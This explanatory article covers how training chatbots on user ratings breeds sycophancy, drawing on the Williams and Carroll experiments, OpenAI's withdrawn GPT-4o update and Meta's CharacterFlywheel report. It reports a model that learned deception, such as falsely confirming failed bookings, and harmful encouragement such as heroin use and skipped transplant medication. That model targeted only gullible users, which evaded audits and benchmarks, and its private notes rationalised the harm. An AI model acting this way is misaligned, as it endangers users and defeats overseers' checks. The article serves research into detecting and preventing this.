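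It's harder to say how much the agreeable chatbot harmed people. In the live chat, nobody knew who was to blame, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so part of each difference could come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Participants answered right after the advice, so the results don't show whether any relationships suffered.

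PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports similar results from experiments in which a flattering version of GPT-4o raised people's opinion of themselves. Some participants discussed gun control with a version told to affirm their views, and some with a version told to question them. Others used a version with no special instructions or talked about cats and dogs, which provided the neutral comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked.

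### How a small preference becomes a consistent habit

In the live chat, people rated the agreeable chatbot less than half a point higher for quality on a seven-point scale. Training on a preference this small can still produce a chatbot that agrees almost all the time.

Suppose that a chatbot can give a frank or an agreeable reply and starts by giving each half the time. If 60% of users prefer the agreeable reply, the usual reward model scores it higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Training then maximises the average score minus the usual penalty for distance from the starting point, $\lambda K$, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The best solution multiplies the starting odds of the agreeable reply by

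$$e^{(r_{\text{agreeable}} - r_{\text{frank}})/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, this is $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, so the chatbot gives the agreeable reply 98% of the time, even though 40% of users preferred the frank one. Real training stops short of the best solution and rewards other qualities too, but it exaggerates majority tastes in the same way.

Training a chatbot to sound pleasant can also make its answers less accurate. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) describes a study in which researchers retrained five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions made more factual errors and agreed with false beliefs more often than the originals. Cheng and colleagues found that warm wording didn't make the same advice more persuasive, but retraining a model to be warm may change the advice it gives.

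### What a model learned from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see how far it would go to get good ratings. They couldn't ethically do this with vulnerable people, so they had language models play the users and rate the replies.

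They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, picked those with the best and worst ratings, and trained the model to produce more replies like the best and fewer like the worst. They then repeated the process with the updated model. They tested four situations:

- **Therapy-style talk:** a user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and gives good ratings to encouragement.
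- **Booking:** a user asks for a ticket or a table, but the booking system fails and the user can't see the error message.
- **Advice about an action:** a user is unsure whether to do something risky, and rates the conversation after deciding.
- **Politics:** a user reveals an opinion and likes to hear agreement.

The model behaved well at the start, apart from some bad advice about risky actions. Within a few rounds, it had learned harmful behaviour in all four situations. It told a chef who had survived an overdose that a small dose of heroin would help him through a stressful evening. It told users it had booked restaurants when the bookings had failed. It encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection.

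Training also changed the model's reasoning. When the researchers let it write private notes before replying, some notes seemed to contain plans for manipulation, but more often they contained excuses for the behaviour that had earned good ratings. A company that checked its chatbot by reading such notes might find a sincere-sounding argument for skipping the medicine.

### Harming only the users who reward it

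Most people trying to stay off heroin would probably give a chatbot a bad rating for suggesting it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment so that only some users were "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, while the rest rated it badly. The model had access to a short description of each user's character, like the notes some chatbots keep from earlier conversations.

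Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others sensible advice. In one test, it received two nearly identical descriptions of a man named Mateo who had shouted at his staff and his wife, one presenting him as independent and the other as gullible. It advised the independent Mateo to look for the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one that his wife should be more submissive.

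A chatbot trained on user ratings can learn to give harmful encouragement even if only a small minority of users reward it. Suppose that 98 of 100 users give good ratings to frank advice and two give them to harmful encouragement. If the chatbot treats everyone alike, frankness gets 98 good ratings and encouragement gets two, so training favours frankness. If it can tell the users apart, it can get all 100 by being frank with the 98 and encouraging the other two, so the majority's preference for frankness doesn't protect those two.

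This result depends on the model having clues about which users are gameable. In follow-up tests, half of the users were gameable and the clues were subtler, such as small differences in the first message. The model could still learn to target gameable users, though in some of these tests it had more trouble telling them from the others. The researchers didn't show that it could find a 2% minority from such faint clues.

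Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. If 2% of users are gameable, someone who reads 30 randomly chosen conversations has about a 55% chance of seeing none with a gameable user ($0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$). Standard tests can be even less useful if their prompts don't describe the user. On one public test of sycophancy, the model scored 0.14 before training with 2% gameable users and 0.13 after.

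### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety training, in which the model learns from examples of good and bad replies. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations. But they improved the model's scores on public tests, lowering its sycophancy score to 0.06, so a company relying on those tests would judge the harmful model to be safer than the original.

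The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles and a five-point scale. Another version kept the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case.

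In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. When the booking system failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass, the model said that subtitles could be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first. The filter had trouble detecting this as deception because it could have been reasonable advice if the system had been working.

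The filter removed most openly harmful therapy-style conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline replies that had passed the filter. This suggests that a filter may need to catch more than the worst examples, because training can make a tendency stronger than it is in any example in the data.

### What simulated users can't show

These experiments show what training on certain ratings can do, but not how many real people give such ratings. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions for the simulated users. In the medication example, the simulated patient skipped a dose, felt wonderful and rated the conversation highly. A real patient might feel guilty, or become ill before giving another rating.

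Real users also leave ratings for many reasons, and most companies combine these ratings with other signals. The experiments optimised the simulated ratings until they stopped rising, which is further than a cautious company would go. But they also used a small model and a simple training method that could only build on replies the model happened to try. A more capable model might find more effective ways to manipulate people.

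The booking result requires the fewest assumptions about users, who don't have to be gullible or prefer harmful advice. If a chatbot falsely says that a restaurant has confirmed a table, anyone who believes it may give an honest thumbs-up before finding out, and that rating rewards the chatbot for lying.

### How OpenAI released a sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

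OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent information. The company had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, and two changes each add 0.6 points to the flattering reply. With either change alone, the frank reply still leads by 0.4 points. With both, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points and training starts to favour flattery, which tests of each change alone would miss.

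OpenAI says only that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. It didn't publish an experiment that removed only this signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from it. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases. Penn State describes a similar finding from a study in which 38 people used a chatbot in daily life for two weeks. Stored details about a user could make the chatbot more likely to agree with them during long conversations.

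### What the tests missed

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests and a small A/B test, which gives the new version to some users and the old one to others. Both gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's tests for approving releases did not measure sycophancy. The company trusted the positive results over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

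The A/B test was a poor check on the new signal because it partly relied on the same kind of data. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training on thumbs ratings makes a chatbot more flattering because users reward flattery, users in the test may reward it too. A good result would then show that the training worked as intended, but not that users were better off.

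OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily and to let users choose among several personalities. In the later post-mortem, it said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some updates early.

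The early trial could repeat the original mistake if volunteers only say whether they like the new version. It would be more useful if they also discussed decisions they could report on later, or if someone else compared the advice they got from both versions.

### Meta's version 12

A second company, Meta, has published a more detailed account of a failed update. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users can create characters and chat with them for fun or companionship, and Meta wanted to make the conversations more engaging.

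Meta's main training signal was a reward model that predicted which of two replies would be more engaging to trained annotators. Its engineers also built smaller models to predict user actions, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. Before releasing a version, they calculated its win rate, or how often the reward model scored its reply higher than the previous version's, with 50% meaning no improvement.

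Meta then ran week-long A/B tests with real users. It measured engagement breadth, roughly the average share of days on which people used the characters, and engagement depth, how much people used them if they used them at all. The table shows the last six versions.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
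| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | **70.7%** | **43.7%** | +0.05% | **−2.9%** |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on conversations from user traffic, but the reward model rated the previous version higher on internal conversations from staff and contractors. The A/B test found almost no change in breadth and a small fall in depth that was only just distinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%).

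Nie and colleagues conclude that version 12 had over-optimised the reward model's score on user traffic. This score predicts annotators' preferences, so the 70.7% doesn't mean that users gave more thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues later cite version 12's failure as one reason to keep the models of user behaviour out of direct reinforcement learning. This hints that version 12's reward included those models, but they don't say so.

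The report also doesn't measure whether users were better off. Depth rises when a person chats with an AI character for longer, whether she is enjoying a story or avoiding her friends. Version 12 is therefore evidence that predicted preference can diverge from engagement under heavy optimisation, as the smaller reward models' scores diverged from the gold model's in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It isn't evidence that version 12 harmed users or that version 13, with its 19.4% gain in depth, helped them.

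After the failure, the engineers decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The table only weakly supports this rule, because versions 11 and 14 exceeded 65% on user traffic and were among the most successful. According to the report, versions 13 to 15 followed the rule, but version 14's win rate was 68.1% by this measure and 64.0% by a second reward model that compares two replies directly.

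The other warning sign was the gap between the two win rates, which was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version in the table. A large gap suggests that the model has learned something specific to one set of conversations instead of becoming more engaging in general. One failure isn't enough to set a precise limit, but the gap appears before any user sees the new version.

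### Why people click the thumb

Nie and colleagues found that models trained to predict thumbs-up clicks learned several things besides the quality of the reply:

- **When people bother to click.** Users often gave no rating to an early question that clarified what they wanted, but clicked once they had a concrete answer. The model therefore favoured long answers over useful questions.
- **How conversations end.** People tended to click when they were leaving, just after the chatbot had thanked them or wished them good night. The model learned to reward flattery.
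- **What the conversation is for.** The ratio of good to bad ratings differed between activities such as romantic role-play and making images. The model could score a reply by recognising the activity without judging how good the reply was.
- **How the user already felt.** The model relied too much on signs of satisfaction earlier in the conversation, so a poor reply to a cheerful user could score well.

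None of these requires anyone to give a false rating or to prefer flattery. A user can click because a character helped her write a speech, and the model attributes her click to the "good night" just before it. Asking for ratings at random points in the conversation would reduce this problem but would interrupt people.

Meta uses thumbs ratings less directly. For each prompt, its system generates several replies, ranks them and trains the next model on the best one if it scores well enough. The thumbs and continuation models contribute to this ranking, but Meta doesn't use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to maximise their scores. This limits the pressure to please, because the ranking can only choose among replies that existing models produce.

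The engineers also removed some comparisons in which the two replies differed greatly in length or number of emojis. This keeps the reward model from learning that people like long replies. But correcting the reward isn't always enough. In one test, the engineers deleted all emojis from the text the reward model saw, so emojis couldn't affect the score. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. The engineers say it copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation, so they began to clean those messages too.

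Old ratings also become less useful as the chatbot and its users change. A reward model trained on data up to late September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in live chats from the November batch with 50.0% accuracy, the same as chance. Adding the November data to the training set raised accuracy to 62.8%.

### Using ratings sparingly

Ratings can still help a company improve a chatbot. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users see failures that no test covers. In a small study at Meta, models that predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation largely agreed with the reward model based on annotators' judgments. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public improved engagement. Meta made many changes at once, including new image features, so these gains don't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

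The earlier example, in which 60% of users prefer agreement, illustrates the effect of giving ratings less weight. If the thumbs provide only a tenth of the reward and the other signals reward agreeable and frank replies equally, the odds of an agreeable reply rise by a factor of 1.5 instead of 58. The chatbot then gives such a reply 60% of the time instead of 98%. If the other signals reward frankness even slightly more, they can cancel this increase.

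But a low weight on ratings isn't enough if the penalty for moving away from the starting point is also weak. When the thumbs ratings make up a tenth of the reward and $\lambda$ is cut from 0.1 to 0.01, the chatbot is back at 98%. A company has to limit how far training moves the chatbot overall, as well as the weight on ratings. It also has to recheck the balance whenever it adds another signal, as OpenAI's update showed.

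Thumbs-down ratings are safer to use for finding problems than for training. If a user complains about a booking, an engineer can read the log, see the hidden error and fix the system. Training directly on the complaint may instead teach the chatbot to hide the next error. Complaints won't reveal flattery that users enjoyed, so someone also has to read conversations that got good ratings.

This argument for limited use is convincing when the company has another way to tell whether a reply is good. It can check the answer to a factual question or a booking, for example. But for advice about a marriage, the other signals may come from annotators who also like agreement, in which case giving less weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings leaves much of the bias in place.

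### Checks that training can't see

A held-out measure has to differ enough from the reward to catch errors in the reward. OpenAI's A/B test used fresh users but similar ratings, so it was a weak check. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing how often a model endorses users' actions, especially when other people think the user is in the wrong. Developers could run this test before a release, and its result doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased.

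A test made up only of quarrels where the user was in the wrong would work poorly if developers turned it into a target, because a chatbot could score well by criticising everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong. The developers would also need a matching set of quarrels where the user was in the right, and some where the blame was shared. They should hide some of these cases from the people who tune the model.

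The experiments on gameable users suggest that the check also has to include the kinds of conversation in which the chatbot gets its ratings, along with any stored description of the user. A developer could copy real conversations, change only the user's character traits and compare the replies. If advice on anger gets worse when the user is described as "gullible", the comparison reveals a problem that an average over all users would hide.

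Combining several signals helps only when their errors differ. In the live-chat experiment, people rated the agreeable chatbot as better and more trustworthy, and were more willing to use it again. A company that combined these three answers would be more confident in the wrong chatbot. It would do better to combine a thumbs-up with a record of whether the booking exists, because flattery can't change that record.

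How the company combines the signals also matters. In a weighted sum, a very high rating can make up for a false statement. Suppose a truthful reply scores 1 for accuracy and 0.4 for user satisfaction, while a lie scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for satisfaction. If satisfaction has twice the weight of accuracy, the truthful reply gets 1.8 and the lie gets 2. A rule that rejects any reply with an accuracy below 0.5 would remove the lie before the company counts satisfaction. The filters that Williams and colleagues tested worked in a similar way, but failed when they couldn't detect the deception.

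### Asking again after a week

Many of these mistakes happen because users are asked for ratings before they know how things turned out. A user who rates a restaurant booking the morning after the dinner knows whether there was a table. Someone who asked for advice about a quarrel with her sister may know after a week whether their conversation went well. A company could ask a random sample of users later what happened and use the answers to decide whether to release a new version.

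The delay before the rating has to be long enough for the harm to appear. In the transplant example, the simulated patient gave the later rating after skipping the medicine but before any damage could show. This rewarded the chatbot for encouraging a risky choice that felt good at first. A follow-up on the same evening would have made the reward worse, and one a week later might still have been too early.

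Asking later also doesn't fully remove the advice's influence on users' answers. If a chatbot has persuaded a user that her sister is selfish, the user may report a week later that cutting off contact was an excellent decision. Questions about events are less prone to this than questions about satisfaction. "Have you spoken to your sister since?" has a factual answer, although the company still has to decide whether speaking to her was a good outcome.

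People who had a bad experience may have stopped using the chatbot, in which case they won't see a question inside the app. Emailing the question to users who agreed to this in advance would reach some of those who left.

Companies will always get fewer delayed answers than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Suppose that 70% of users say advice from the old version worked out, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 65% with the new one. It needs about 1,400 answers for each version, so if one person in ten replies, it has to ask 14,000 people about each. That is a lot for a small company, but OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

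Training directly on delayed answers would be much harder. A user may have had 20 conversations in the week before she says things went well, and the company can't easily tell which reply helped. For now, delayed questions are better suited to choosing between whole versions of a chatbot than to rewarding individual messages. Keeping them out of the reward also keeps them useful as a check.

### What companies have disclosed

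In its two posts, OpenAI confirmed that it used thumbs ratings in training and promised to focus more on long-term satisfaction. It did not say in either post how heavily it weighted the thumbs signal, whether it kept the signal after the rollback, or how it would measure long-term satisfaction. If OpenAI counted how often people come back, it would still reward sycophancy, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the agreeable chatbot.

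Meta's report gives much more detail, including the failed version, but it covers a product built for entertainment and companionship. The latest version it lists dates from March 2025, a year before the report appeared. At that point, Meta used thumbs-up ratings and continued conversations to help select training examples, trained mainly on annotators' preferences, and judged success by engagement. A company could follow the same procedure but judge success by users' well-being some time later, to learn whether the extra conversations had helped them.
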